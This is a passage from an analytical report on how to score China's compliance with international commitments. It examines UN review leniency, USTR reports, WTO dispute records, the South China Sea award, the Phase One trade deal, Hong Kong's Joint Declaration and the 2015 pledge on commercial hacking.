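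Having many governments judge compliance, instead of one rival, does not necessarily solve the problem, because those governments have interests too, and some have reasons to be lenient. The WTO uses this approach in its trade policy reviews, and members will next examine American policy on 16–18 December 2026, according to Kanth (2026), in *WTO*.

### Governments that go easy on China

*Be My Friendly Reviewers* (Lu 2024) tested whether Chinese money buys kinder treatment in the UN's Universal Periodic Review. In this process, governments review every UN member's human rights record about every five years and make recommendations. Lu used all 90,938 recommendations from the first three rounds, which included reviews of China in 2009, 2013 and 2018. Each government has only 45 seconds to speak about the country under review, so it has to choose what to raise.

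Lu gave each recommendation a severity score, weighting its topic at 70 percent and the action it requests at 30 percent. Topics range from 1 for subjects such as social welfare to 3 for those most sensitive to China, such as political freedom and the treatment of minorities. Actions range from 1 for encouragement to continue to 3 for a specific change of policy. Telling China to change a law on minorities therefore scores 3, and telling it to keep up its welfare programmes scores 1. Lu then combined the severity of each country's recommendations with their number to get a harshness score.

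Countries that had received more Chinese development money per person in the years before a review tended to be gentler reviewers. An increase of one standard deviation, about $2,765 per person, was associated with a fall of 0.35 in harshness from an average of 1.9, enough to put an average reviewer in the most lenient third. But that is a lot of money per person, and because the model is linear, an increase of $500 would be associated with a fall of only about 0.06.

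The effect depended on what the reviewing government already thought about human rights. Lu sorted countries into thirds by how closely the topics they raised with all countries resembled the topics China raised. China raised social and economic rights 377 times and civil and political rights 3 times, while the United States raised them 61 and 345 times, respectively. Among countries that had received debt relief or a large increase in new Chinese projects, the middle third responded most, becoming about as lenient as the average country in the third closest to China. The closest third was already lenient and had little room to become more so. The most distant third, mainly liberal democracies, stayed critical.

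The study shows a correlation, and China may send more money to governments that were already inclined to review it kindly. Lu measures the money before each review and controls for income, type of government and voting at the UN. The test of the three groups also controls for how harsh each country was in the previous round. These steps reduce the problem but do not rule it out. The finding that distant countries resist the influence of Chinese money is less certain than it sounds, because few of them received much.

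The harshness score does seem to measure something real. In October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council rejected a Western-backed proposal on China's treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Most of the countries Lu had classed as harsh reviewers voted for the proposal, and only two of the others did.

Lu measured leniency, and a lenient review can be accurate. Lu points out that a government that wants to please Beijing doesn't have to lie, because it can talk about poverty reduction and leave out political prisoners. USTR's call for unresolved issues is also selective, but it distorts the picture in the opposite direction. In both cases, every statement could be true and the overall impression still wrong. Lu also cites earlier studies which found that governments in these reviews go easy on their allies and are strict with their adversaries, so a government's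 interests can make its scores either more lenient or harsher.

### When an interested scorekeeper is right

Dismissing a report just because its author has something to gain would be a mistake. We can infer the likely direction of a report's errors from its author's interest, but not how many there are. The party with the strongest motive to complain may also have the best evidence, because it has paid to find it.

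WTO members are supposed to tell one another about their subsidies, and most Chinese subsidies come from provincial and local governments. According to the 2018 edition of USTR's compliance report, China took 15 years to report any provincial or local subsidies, and even then mostly listed ones it had ended after an American challenge. The United States brought five cases covering hundreds of prohibited subsidies, which it says it could do only because of its own extensive investigations. Most other members lacked the resources to do the same. The United States also sent the WTO a list of 44 state trading enterprises that China had not reported, and China then filed its first notice of such firms since 2003.

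These accounts of USTR's successes come from USTR itself. But a neutral scorekeeper relying on China's official notices would have missed most of the subsidies. MOFCOM is also an interested party, but a panel upheld its complaint about American clean-energy subsidies.

Two rates help to separate bias from accuracy. The detection rate is the share of real breaches that a scorekeeper finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of kept commitments that it wrongly marks as broken. Suppose a state had 100 commitments come due and broke 20 of them. Three imaginary scorekeepers might report the following:

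| Scorekeeper | Real breaches found | Kept commitments marked as broken | Reported breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival with good evidence | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 24% |
| Neutral body with little evidence | 4 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 8% |
| Rival that counts every grievance | 16 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 48% |

The first rival is biased, since it raises false alarms twice as often as the neutral body, but its estimate is much closer to the true 20 percent. Its accusations are also correct more often, two-thirds of the time (16 of 24) compared with half for the neutral body (4 of 8). The second rival finds the same 16 breaches, but only a third of its accusations are correct (16 of 48).

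Readers can't easily tell the two rivals apart, because both publish long reports full of genuine breaches and differ only in how they treat the commitments that the state kept. USTR doesn't publish a list of kept commitments, so its false alarm rate is unknown. Its investigations probably give it a higher detection rate in trade than most other governments have, though it must miss some breaches because companies are afraid to report them and some subsidies are secret. The same difficulty affects British government reports on Hong Kong, the American investigation into the 2020 "Phase One" trade deal and American allegations about Chinese nuclear tests.

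It also isn't always obvious what an interested government wants to find. That depends on what it is trying to justify at the time, so American reports may not always lean the same way. In the 2018 edition, USTR defends a policy that had put tariffs on $250 billion of Chinese goods, and a favourable verdict would have undercut that policy. An administration that had just signed an agreement with China might prefer to report that the agreement was working. USTR's statement that China had taken steps to implement the last of its key commitments by 2006 comes from a period when Washington still hoped that WTO membership would change China.

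### How to make such a score credible

A government could make its score easier for outsiders to trust by publishing its criteria before it starts scoring. USTR could list each commitment in China's WTO entry documents with its due date, and mark it as kept, partly kept, broken, disputed or not yet due. It could put objections to China's economic model in a separate chapter. Outsiders could then check a random sample of entries, including those marked as kept, to estimate the false alarm rate.

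Readers can also give extra weight to evidence that goes against the author's interest. USTR's favourable remark about 2006 is stronger evidence than the same remark from MOFCOM would be, and the reverse would apply if MOFCOM admitted that Washington had met some of its obligations. But some apparent admissions help the author's case. The phrase "periodic non-compliance", an apparent concession to Beijing, supports USTR's argument that WTO rules can't deal with China and that the United States must act outside them. Similarly, USTR wrote in its 2017 edition, under President Trump, that the United States had erred in supporting China's entry on the terms it did. An earlier administration had made that decision, so admitting the error did very little harm to USTR's own interests.

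Finally, the accused government should be able to answer a report before it is published. China now usually replies in a press statement afterward, which lets it reject the whole report without addressing particular entries. A right of reply would not help if China refused to use it properly. According to USTR, during the WTO's ten years of special reviews, China would not answer other members' questions in writing beforehand and gave only oral statements, contrary to the agreed procedure. Even so, if USTR sent each entry to Beijing and printed the answer beside it, readers could see which facts China disputed, which it accepted while denying a breach, and which questions it left unanswered.

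## Rulings by trade panels and tribunals

The members of a trade panel or tribunal represent neither side and must give legal reasons, so their rulings are better evidence of a breach than one government's report on another. WTO rulings have produced some of the most favourable figures on China. By October 2021, China had seriously failed to comply with the outcome in only one of 27 completed cases. But this figure covers only what China did after another government brought a case against it, so it doesn't show how often China keeps WTO rules in the first place.

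### How a WTO dispute runs

A government begins a dispute by formally asking another for consultations. If the talks fail, it asks the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes all members, to set up a panel. The accused government can block the first request but not the second. The panel hears both sides and issues a report, either side can appeal, and the members then adopt the result, which makes it binding. The loser gets a limited period to change the offending measure. If the winner thinks the change is inadequate, it can ask for a ruling on compliance and may eventually get permission to retaliate with its own trade barriers. In March 2026, for example, Indonesia asked for permission to retaliate against the European Union (EU) about two weeks after the EU missed a deadline in a palm oil dispute, as World Trade Scanner (2026) reported.

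The losing government does not have to pay for damage done before the compliance deadline, so it can profit from an illegal measure for as long as the case lasts. Since December 2019, it has also been able to avoid the deadline altogether by appealing. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped working then because the United States blocked the appointment of its members, so nobody can hear the appeal and the ruling never becomes binding. China, the EU and some other members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead.

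### One major failure in 27 cases

The count of 27 cases comes from *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, a chapter by the legal scholar Weihuan Zhou (not the former diplomat Zhou Xiaoming). By 1 October 2021, other WTO members had filed 47 disputes against China. Several governments often complain about the same measure, and grouping those complaints leaves 34 separate matters. Six were still in litigation and one had lapsed. China had settled 15 of the 27 completed matters and implemented rulings in the other 12. The grouping involves some judgment because there is "no authoritative list" of matters, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026), a post on a trade law blog.

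China's one major failure to comply concerned films. In 2007 the United States challenged China's limits on who could import and distribute foreign books, recordings and films, and the WTO adopted a ruling against China in January 2010. China had long regarded its state monopoly on importing such goods as essential to censorship, but it opened up imports of all of them except films. In 2012 it agreed instead to admit more American films and give foreign rights holders a larger share of the revenue. The United States later claimed that China had not fully carried out that deal either, according to *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (2018), a paper by Bacchus, Lester and Zhu for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The film case disproves the claim in *Why China Hasn't Broken WTO Rules* (2018), an opinion article in Caixin Global, that China has carried out all rulings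 against it "without exception".

China's score depends on how one treats settlements and delays:

| Cases counted | Outcomes implemented | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All completed cases, as Zhou scores them | 26 of 27 | 96% |
| Two settlements without published detail left out | 24 of 25 | 96% |
| Those two settlements counted as failures | 24 of 27 | 89% |
| Litigated cases only | 11 of 12 | 92% |
| Litigated cases, with only implementation within three years of the complaint counted as a success | At most 6 of 12 | At most 50% |

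The two settlements without published detail ended complaints by Mexico about textile subsidies and by Brazil about barriers to sugar. Leaving them out barely changes China's score, but taking speed into account changes it much more. Six of the 12 litigated cases were about trade remedies, the extra duties a government puts on imports it judges to be subsidised or dumped (sold abroad too cheaply). Each of the other six took at least three years from the start of consultations to implementation. The 50 percent is a maximum because it counts every trade remedy case as prompt, and some were not. Judging China by speed is also harsh, since much of the delay was the time the WTO takes to hear a case, and a government that defends itself honestly and loses would fail the same test.

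In an earlier count, Bacchus and colleagues found 22 completed matters up to 2018. In all but one, which the complaining government did not pursue, China took "some action to move toward greater market access". China could meet that standard by fixing only part of a problem, so the result supports the claim that China responds to WTO cases but doesn't show that it did everything the rulings required.

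These rates do not measure the share of WTO commitments that China keeps. A government that loses a WTO case has broken a trade rule, and it then has a second commitment, to obey the ruling. In Zhou's 12 litigated cases, China was found to have broken trade rules in all 12 and then carried out the ruling in 11. Critics and defenders can therefore cite the same cases. USTR includes WTO cases in its annual compliance reports, and a Chinese business association objected that these were "irrelevant" as evidence that China had broken the rules, according to Inside Trade's *Chinese business rep*. The objection is reasonable for cases that were settled, because no panel found a breach, but it is wrong for cases that China lost, because removing an illegal measure does not undo the earlier breach.

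### Delay, repetition and "paper compliance"

A government can obey every ruling against it and still gain a lot from breaking the rules. China charged higher duties on car parts imported as kits for a whole car. The case against these duties took about three and a half years, and by the time China repealed them in 2009, its car industry was the second-largest in the world by output. China later gave large subsidies to electric and other new-energy vehicles. Zhou treats these subsidies as a new policy in the same protected industry, one that the earlier ruling did nothing to prevent.

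Cases about trade remedies are a more serious problem for China's score. When China loses one, its Ministry of Commerce usually reopens the investigation, and the duty stays in force in the meantime. The ministry can then decide to keep the duty on better grounds. Such duties normally expire after five years unless a review extends them. China's duties on American electrical steel lasted the full term, from April 2010 to April 2015, and those on American chicken lasted more than seven years. China settled the case on European steel fasteners and reopened its investigation, but the duties it imposed in December 2009 were still in force in 2021. Zhou's table classes all three cases as implemented. That may be right legally, but an exporter who had paid the duty for as long as it lasted would have gained very little from the ruling.

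China also brought back measures similar to ones it had just removed. It lost one case over export limits on raw materials and another over rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and had lifted both sets of restrictions by 2015. In 2016, the United States and the EU challenged Chinese export limits on other raw materials, and China quickly removed those too. These cases count as several successes in the table because China implemented each outcome, but a scorer interested in whether China had accepted the underlying rule would count a repeat offence.

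In *Paper Compliance* (2013), law professor Timothy Webster agrees that China has a strong record of implementing rulings and has reformed its laws to do so, but he makes the broader criticism that changing a law doesn't guarantee a change in practice. China left many inconsistent regulations in place after several rulings, and its political and legal systems gave officials various ways to avoid compliance.

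In the card payments case, for example, China repealed several of the offending documents in 2013, but Ezell found that no foreign firm had a licence by January 2020. Zhou's table lists the case as implemented because China revised its regulations. If we count it as a failure, the overall rate falls from 96 to 93 percent (25 of 27). Zhou acknowledges a similar uncertainty about books and recordings, where outsiders can't tell whether officials judge import applications by the published criteria or as they please.

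### What other members do with rulings

Zhou replies that these loopholes are open to every WTO member and that the United States and the EU have used them more. The best-known example is "zeroing", an American method of calculating dumping. To decide whether a foreign firm is dumping, officials compare its export prices with its home prices. Under zeroing, they count the price gap on sales below the home price but treat the gap on sales above it as zero, instead of letting the two offset each other. If a firm sold half its goods at $10 below the home price and half at $10 above it, the average gap would be zero, but zeroing would produce a dumping margin of $5 a unit. The United States kept using the method despite a series of rulings against it. A WTO ruling binds only the parties to that dispute and often covers only one investigation, so a government can repeat the practice in the next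 one.

Some American cases have stayed open for decades. In July 2026 the United States was still filing status reports on a copyright ruling from 2000, and the EU told other members that it wanted to resolve the case "as soon as possible", according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026). At a meeting in February, the United States reported on four unresolved cases, and the EU and Indonesia also reported on theirs, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). China gave no report, even on its film case, so a member's absence from the list does not prove full compliance.

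These examples show that China is not unusual in delaying or minimising compliance, but not that it complies more often than the United States. Members had brought 156 disputes against the United States by October 2021, more than three times as many as against China, so the United States would probably have more unresolved cases even if both countries complied at the same rate. Zhou says that China's record outside trade remedies is better than those of the other main players, but the chapter has no comparable table for the United States.

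The dispute over American clean-energy tax credits raises a different scoring problem. The credits paid a bonus to projects that used American steel and iron and a minimum share of American components. The United States did not contest that this broke the rules China cited, according to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), an analysis for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. The only American defence was an exception for measures that protect public morals, in this case against unfair competition. The panel rejected it in January 2026. American officials had promoted the law on economic grounds, and the steel bonus excluded steel from allies such as Japan and Canada as well as from China. Projects using foreign steel also still received the basic credit, which was hard to reconcile with a moral objection to the steel.

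ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* reported that the panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonuses by 1 October 2026. The United States appealed in February to the Appellate Body, which it had disabled, so the recommendation never became binding. A count like Zhou's would leave this case out of the compliance rate as unfinished, even though the United States had conceded the breach. Members can therefore protect their scores by appealing in this way, because they avoid a binding ruling. China also did this after losing its case against American duties on solar panels, but that appeal did not protect a Chinese measure.

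### China's record since 2021

China agreed to binding arbitration in its dispute with the EU over patents that technical standards depend on, giving up the chance to block a ruling. Chinese courts had issued anti-suit injunctions, which forbid patent owners to sue in other countries. In one case, a court in Wuhan threatened a fine of 1 million yuan a day. The EU complained in February 2022. A panel rejected most of the EU's claims in April 2025, but on appeal the arbitrators ruled for the EU in July and gave China 90 days to comply, according to JD Supra's *EU v China* and Rouse's *Chinese SEP Practices Under WTO Challenge*.

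On 23 September 2025, well within the deadline, China's top court issued a notice withdrawing the antisuit policy. But ip fray's *China withdrew antisuit policy 'to the extent that it ever existed'* (2026) reports that the notice withdrew it only "to the extent that it ever existed". The policy had never been written down, so its withdrawal is hard to check. EU Reporter's *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU, China announces withdrawal of its anti-suit* (2026) reports that the European Commission said it would keep monitoring the situation for that reason.

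China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (April 2026), a specialist blog post, judged that implementation "remains partial". It identified no new anti-suit injunctions since the ruling, but ordinary searches of the court's website did not turn up the notice, and court materials still celebrated the earlier injunctions. European courts had meanwhile begun issuing similar orders, which may have made Chinese judges reluctant to renounce the practice fully. On conduct alone, China appears to have complied with the central demand. A scorer who also required it to publish and explain the change would mark the case as partly kept.

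Adding one case doesn't bring Zhou's count up to date, because the six matters pending in 2021 and any filed since would also need scoring. In March 2026 the WTO set up another panel, at the EU's request, to examine whether Chinese courts may set worldwide patent royalties without both parties' consent. Until the panel rules, this is an alleged breach.

### Which disputes reach a panel

Governments choose which WTO cases to bring, so the cases are not a random sample of China's conduct. WTO members together filed only 13 new disputes in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). The United States brought, alone or jointly, 16 of the 20 completed cases against China that did not concern trade remedies, so the sample largely reflects what mattered to American industries and what American lawyers thought they could prove.

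The selection of cases can make China's record look worse or better than it is. Governments tend to bring cases they expect to win, so the share of cases China loses would exaggerate how often it breaks the rules. But governments also leave many suspected breaches unchallenged. In 2020, for instance, Chinese officials reportedly told state-owned firms informally to stop importing Australian coal. Such an instruction is hard to bring before a panel because there is no published measure to challenge. Companies' fear of retaliation probably prevents other cases.

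Panels have never ruled on some of China's broadest promises. China agreed to let market forces set prices and to have state-owned firms buy and sell on commercial terms, but by the time of Zhou's chapter no government had used either promise in a case. No panel published a ruling on whether China's entry terms let others treat it as a non-market economy after 2016, because China suspended its own case on the question.

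A state can comply with most rulings against it and still leave most of its breaches in place. Suppose a hypothetical state has 200 measures that break trade rules, and other governments challenge 27 of them. If the state removes 26, it has complied in 96 percent of the cases but corrected only 13 percent of its breaches. *Does China Comply with Its WTO Obligations?* (2019), a blog post by one of the Cato authors, separates China's response to rulings from its compliance with WTO rules in general. This distinction explains how American officials could call the WTO ineffective against China while scholars praised China's response to WTO rulings.

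The measures that governments challenged may also have been relatively easy for China to give up. Zhou observes that ending tax rebates for chipmakers and subsidies for wind power equipment fitted China's own plans and did little harm to the industries concerned. The rare earths case was harder, because China regarded control over its natural resources as a matter of sovereignty and conservation. China still removed the restrictions, but it had begun to see this as compatible with reforming the industry.

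### The South China Sea award

By contrast, China rejected the most famous ruling against it as illegitimate and refused to implement it. In 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified. China argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction and refused to take part, though it published a position paper that the tribunal considered. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled largely for the Philippines. It found, among other things, that even the largest of the Spratly Islands did not entitle its owner to an exclusive economic zone, the area up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a state controls fishing and minerals.

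Cohen (2019), in *Law and Power in China's International Relations*, calls China's argument about jurisdiction "plausible, but not persuasive". The convention binds its parties to comply with such rulings whether or not they take part, so China's refusal is strong evidence of a breach. It is less clear how much of the award China has disobeyed in practice. Filipino fishermen reportedly regained access to the disputed Scarborough Shoal in 2016, and one specialist claimed in 2019 that China had quietly complied with most of the award. Cohen found that claim inadequately confirmed. If it were true, China's conduct would count as compliance under the definition used here, even though Beijing denounced the ruling.

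Other powerful states have rejected such rulings. The United States rejected a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice in favour of Nicaragua. Russia rejected an award over its seizure of the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, although it released the ship and crew and said it was acting under Russian law. India, by contrast, accepted a 2014 award that favoured Bangladesh in a maritime boundary dispute.

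One possible reason why China treated the WTO and the South China Sea tribunal so differently is that it believed it had consented only to the WTO's authority. China spent years negotiating its entry to the WTO and accepted demanding terms, including an average tariff ceiling of about 10 percent, compared with 31 percent for Brazil, as Shaffer and Gao describe. It knew that membership came with compulsory dispute settlement. It also consented to arbitration by ratifying the law of the sea convention, but with exceptions that it believed ruled out the Philippine case. However, whether a government accepts that it consented may partly depend on the stakes, since it has more reason to deny a tribunal's authority when it expects to lose something important.

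The stakes seem to affect whether states comply. The South China Sea award concerned territory and security, while most WTO cases concerned money, and China's one major failure to comply at the WTO involved the politically sensitive film industry. But high stakes do not always lead to refusal. China complied with rulings on books and rare earths, and India accepted a maritime ruling against it. Anyone using the WTO rate to forecast compliance with an AI agreement would have to decide how closely the agreement's stakes resemble those of a trade dispute.

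A WTO member that wins a case can eventually get the organisation's permission to restrict the loser's trade, whereas the Philippines had no comparable way to make China obey the South China Sea award. But the threat of retaliation doesn't always work. Bacchus and colleagues point out that the EU continued to ban hormone-treated beef after losing a WTO case to the United States and Canada. Countries also sometimes comply without such a threat, as India did when it accepted its maritime loss to a much weaker neighbour. Consent, stakes and the threat of retaliation all differed between China's trade cases and the South China Sea award, so comparing the two can't establish how much each factor mattered.

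## Single agreements scored in several ways

Critics of China cite the 2020 "Phase One" trade deal, the 1984 Sino-British Joint Declaration on Hong Kong and the 2015 US–China pledge on commercial hacking. No tribunal has ruled on any of them. The text of each is public and much of China's conduct is well documented, so we can see how much of the disagreement is about what China did and how much is about how to score it.

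### The Phase One trade deal

In January 2020 President Trump and Vice Premier Liu He signed a deal that paused the trade war between their countries. China promised that over 2020 and 2021 it would buy at least $200 billion more of certain American goods and services than its 2017 baseline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). Few commitments between states are as precise as this one, which says that China "shall ensure" the increase and divides it into $77.7 billion in manufactured goods, $52.4 billion in energy, $37.9 billion in services and $32 billion in farm goods.

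Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, tracked the purchases. Including the baseline, China had to buy $502.4 billion over the two years and bought $288.8 billion, or 57 percent, according to The Jakarta Post's *China didn't buy any of $200 billion US exports pledged in deal* (2022). The Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s trade deal with China* (2022) also quotes Bown's conclusion that China bought "none of the additional $200 billion".

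Both results come from the same data. The baseline for two years was $302.4 billion, so China could have scored 60 percent without increasing its purchases at all, and it did slightly worse than that. For a promise to increase something, a better score is:

share of the promised increase delivered = (actual purchases − baseline) ÷ (promised purchases − baseline)

Here that gives (288.8 − 302.4) ÷ 200, or about minus 7 percent.

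The US government uses different totals. In the Federal Register's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), USTR put China's promised purchases at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion, which means China bought about 59 percent of what it promised. USTR does not explain why its total is over $30 billion higher than Bown's, but the difference hardly matters, because China's purchases of about $318 billion were also below the baseline of about $335 billion that remains after subtracting the extra $200 billion.

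The same government gave China a far better score when the deal was new. USTR's *Interim Report on Agricultural Trade between the United States and China* (2020), issued with the Department of Agriculture eleven days before the presidential election, counted 50 of 57 farm commitments as implemented, or 88 percent. These commitments concerned rules rather than quantities. For example, China had lifted its ban on American poultry and agreed terms for importing blueberries and avocados. The number of American facilities that could export farm goods to China had risen from about 1,500 to more than 4,000.

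The 57 commitments are only those "that have specific deadlines". USTR (2020) left out that qualification in its press release, which referred to "at least 50 of the 57 technical commitments". USTR also didn't identify the seven that China had not carried out, so readers can't tell whether they were important.

USTR also calculated that China had reached 71 percent of its farm purchase target for 2020. That figure counted sales not yet shipped, which a buyer can still cancel.

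| What the scorer measures | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Extra purchases, 2020–21 (Bown) | None of $200 billion | 0% |
| All promised purchases, 2020–21 (Bown) | $288.8 billion of $502.4 billion | 57% |
| All promised purchases, 2020–21 (USTR, 2025) | About $318 billion of $535 billion | 59% |
| Promised purchases of goods only, 2020–21 (Congressional Research Service) | Not stated in dollars | 60% |
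| Farm purchases for 2020, including unshipped sales, by October 2020 (USTR) | $23.6 billion | 71% |
| Farm commitments with deadlines, by October 2020 (USTR) | 50 of 57 | 88% |

If we add the purchase promise to the 57 farm commitments and count them all equally, China kept 50 of 58, or 86 percent. But that gives a $200 billion promise the same weight as the terms for importing blueberries. Reporting the two results separately is more informative. China broke the purchase commitment, and by October 2020 it had kept most of the farm commitments with deadlines, at least by USTR's count.

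The farm score also depends on when it is measured. In 2025 China let the registrations of more than 400 American beef plants lapse, which the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS, 2026) called a violation of the deal. After Trump and Xi met in May 2026, the White House listed the renewal of those registrations among the results, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*. A scorer could therefore mark the same market as open in 2020, closed in 2025 and reopened after the renewals.

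### The pandemic defence and the American investigation

In Xinhua's *China hopes U.S. will view implementation of phase-one trade deal objectively, rationally* (2026), China's commerce ministry says that China met its commitments on intellectual property, finance and agriculture on schedule and fully delivered on "the expansion of trade cooperation", despite the pandemic, supply chain disruptions and a global downturn. Xinhua gives no figure for purchases. If "expansion of trade cooperation" means the promised $200 billion increase, the claim of full delivery is false.

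The pandemic is a better defence than the claim of full compliance, but it explains only part of the shortfall, as the Peterson Institute concluded about the deal's first year (Fortune, 2021). The Congressional Research Service also blames China's efforts to buy food and energy from more countries, which was a policy choice. It adds that China rushed shipping containers home from American ports before exporters could refill them, which may have held back some American sales. Bown found that China's goods purchases were more than 40 percent short in 2020 and still 40 percent short over the two years combined, so China hardly caught up in 2021.

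The agreement gives the defence limited support. It requires the two governments to consult each other if a natural disaster or other unforeseeable event delays a party, but it does not cancel the obligation. China can also point to a clause under which purchases would be made "at market prices based on commercial considerations". This is in tension with the duty to "ensure" a fixed total, because commercial buyers might not want that much. However, the same clause allows market conditions to affect the timing of purchases "within any given year", and does not mention reducing the total.

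The deal may also have raised purchases even though China broke it. American exports to China had fallen during the trade war, so returning close to the 2017 level was an improvement on 2019. That is a fair argument about the deal's effect, but China had promised to exceed the 2017 level by a stated amount.

Some of the other commitments are hard to score because they required little. China agreed to review applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express but did not commit to licensing them, so it could have rejected all three and still kept its promise. It also agreed not to force foreign firms to hand over technology, which it had always denied doing. It could therefore claim to comply from the first day, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise because officials often make such demands orally.

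On 24 October 2025 USTR opened an investigation into China's implementation of the deal under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs over violations of trade agreements. USTR (2025) said China "appears not to have lived up to its commitments", and its formal notice included agriculture among the apparent failures. The criticism on agriculture could be consistent with the praise of 2020, given what happened to the beef plants, but USTR did not say which of the 50 commitments it now considered broken.

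USTR had reasons besides China's conduct to open the investigation. Bloomberg Law's *China Tariff Probe to Stay Despite Trump-Xi Deal, Greer Says* (2025) reports that observers saw it as leverage for Trump's coming meeting with Xi, though the investigation continued after the two leaders agreed a truce. In August 2026 the law firm Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) expected a determination by the fall. *Tariff Tracker* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, lists a hearing in December 2025 but no determination as of 25 November 2026.

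A finding against China would still come from one party to the deal. Baker Botts' *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation into China's Implementation of Phase One* (2025) explains that the agreement provides for consultations between the two governments but no third-party judge. If they can't settle a complaint within 90 days, either side may take proportionate action. Baker Botts was surprised that USTR's notice did not mention this procedure. Trade data establish the shortfall in purchases, but the breaches involving technology transfer and intellectual property are still only alleged.

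China in turn complains that American export controls and investment restrictions violated "the spirit of the agreement". The agreement lets China request consultations if it believes American actions are affecting its ability to make the purchases. Export controls may well have reduced some sales, but the ministry's complaint, as Xinhua reports it, does not identify any clause that the United States broke.

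### Hong Kong's "high degree of autonomy"

The Joint Declaration is worded much more vaguely, so China's performance is harder to measure. In 1984 China promised that after the 1997 handover Hong Kong would enjoy "a high degree of autonomy, except in foreign and defence affairs". Hong Kong would have its own executive, legislative and judicial powers, and its courts would have the final say in its cases. Its laws would remain "basically unchanged", the law would protect freedoms such as speech and assembly, and these policies would last for 50 years. The text does not define a "high degree" and gives no court the power to settle disputes.

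Britain did not declare a breach until 2016, more than 18 years after the handover. It has now declared four:

| Britain's finding | China's conduct | Dependence on vague terms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Removal of the bookseller Lee Bo to the mainland | Low; the dispute is mostly about the facts |
| July 2020 | National security law for Hong Kong | Mixed |
| November 2020 | New rules for disqualifying legislators | High |
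| March 2021 | Changes to Hong Kong's elections | High |

Lee disappeared from Hong Kong in December 2015. Britain concluded that he had been taken to the mainland against his will and without due process under Hong Kong law. If mainland agents seized him in Hong Kong, China breached the declaration on almost any reading, because it promised that the law would protect personal freedom and made Hong Kong's government responsible for public order. Lee said publicly that he had gone voluntarily, but a fellow bookseller, Lam Wing-kee, later said that Lee had privately told him the opposite. This dispute is about evidence, so a clearer definition of autonomy would not have resolved it.

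The national security law raises both kinds of issue. Beijing wrote the law and applied it to Hong Kong without a vote in the city's legislature. Whether that is compatible with a high degree of autonomy is partly a matter of judgment. China argues that national security is a central government responsibility in any country, while Britain can reply that the declaration reserved only foreign and defence affairs for Beijing. Britain has a stronger argument about the courts, because the law allows mainland authorities to take over certain cases and try them in mainland courts, which is difficult to reconcile with Hong Kong's power of final adjudication. A scorer could reasonably treat the claim about autonomy as disputed and still find that this provision broke a specific commitment.

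The two later findings depend more on the word "autonomy". In November 2020 Beijing authorised the removal of legislators whom the Hong Kong government considered disloyal, and four lost their seats immediately. In March 2021 it decided on an electoral overhaul that cut directly elected seats from 35 to 20 while enlarging the legislature from 70 seats to 90. Many people saw this as the end of meaningful opposition, but the declaration requires only that the legislature be "constituted by elections". It does not require that voters choose every member directly or that all parties can stand. The aim of universal suffrage appears in the Basic Law, the Hong Kong constitution that China enacted in 1990. Britain called the electoral changes a clear breach. There is a good case that imposing them from Beijing left Hong Kong with less autonomy than the declaration promised, though it is less clear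 than the case of a missed purchase target.

Britain has said since March 2021 that China is in a state of "ongoing non-compliance", and has repeated this in later editions of its six-monthly report to Parliament. The repetitions are not new breaches, so counting one for each report would add two a year even if China's conduct did not change. Counting only formal declarations would add none after 2021, even if conditions became much worse.

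A score for the whole declaration would also have to include the commitments China has kept. For example, Hong Kong still has its own currency and customs territory, and does not pay taxes to Beijing. A clause-by-clause count would therefore give China partial credit, but it would not reflect the harm to Hong Kong residents imprisoned for political speech.

China's broadest defence is that the Sino-British Joint Declaration no longer matters. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman called it a historical document with no practical significance, and China denies that Britain has any right to supervise Hong Kong. One argument for this view is that the promises appear in a paragraph where China alone "declares" its policies. But in a later paragraph the two governments "agree to implement the preceding declarations". A promise about the 50 years after 1997 would also make no sense if it expired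 in 1997. China has a stronger case when it says the declaration gave Britain no continuing role in governing Hong Kong, since a state can be entitled to complain about a broken treaty without having the power to enforce it.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The pledge did not ban espionage in general. Washington wanted to keep spying on foreign companies for national security, but objected to a government stealing secrets to help its own firms compete.

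To prove a breach, an accuser must therefore show that the Chinese government carried out or knowingly supported a theft, and that it did so to help a business. The purpose is particularly hard to prove. If hackers steal the design of a jet engine, for example, China's air force might want it, but so might a state-owned company that makes airliners. Unless investigators can trace where the design went, they have to infer the purpose from the choice of target.

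The first accusations came within weeks. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into several American companies, beginning the day after the agreement. Most of the targets were technology or pharmaceutical firms with little obvious intelligence value. CrowdStrike said it had blocked the intrusions. The pledge refers to theft and does not mention attempts, so a further question is whether blocked intrusions violate it.

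The broader pattern was more favourable to China. In June 2016 another security firm, FireEye, published a study of 262 network intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for its government. Intrusions had dropped steeply, but FireEye found 13 groups that had continued to break into corporate networks after September 2015, so the fall did not prove full compliance.

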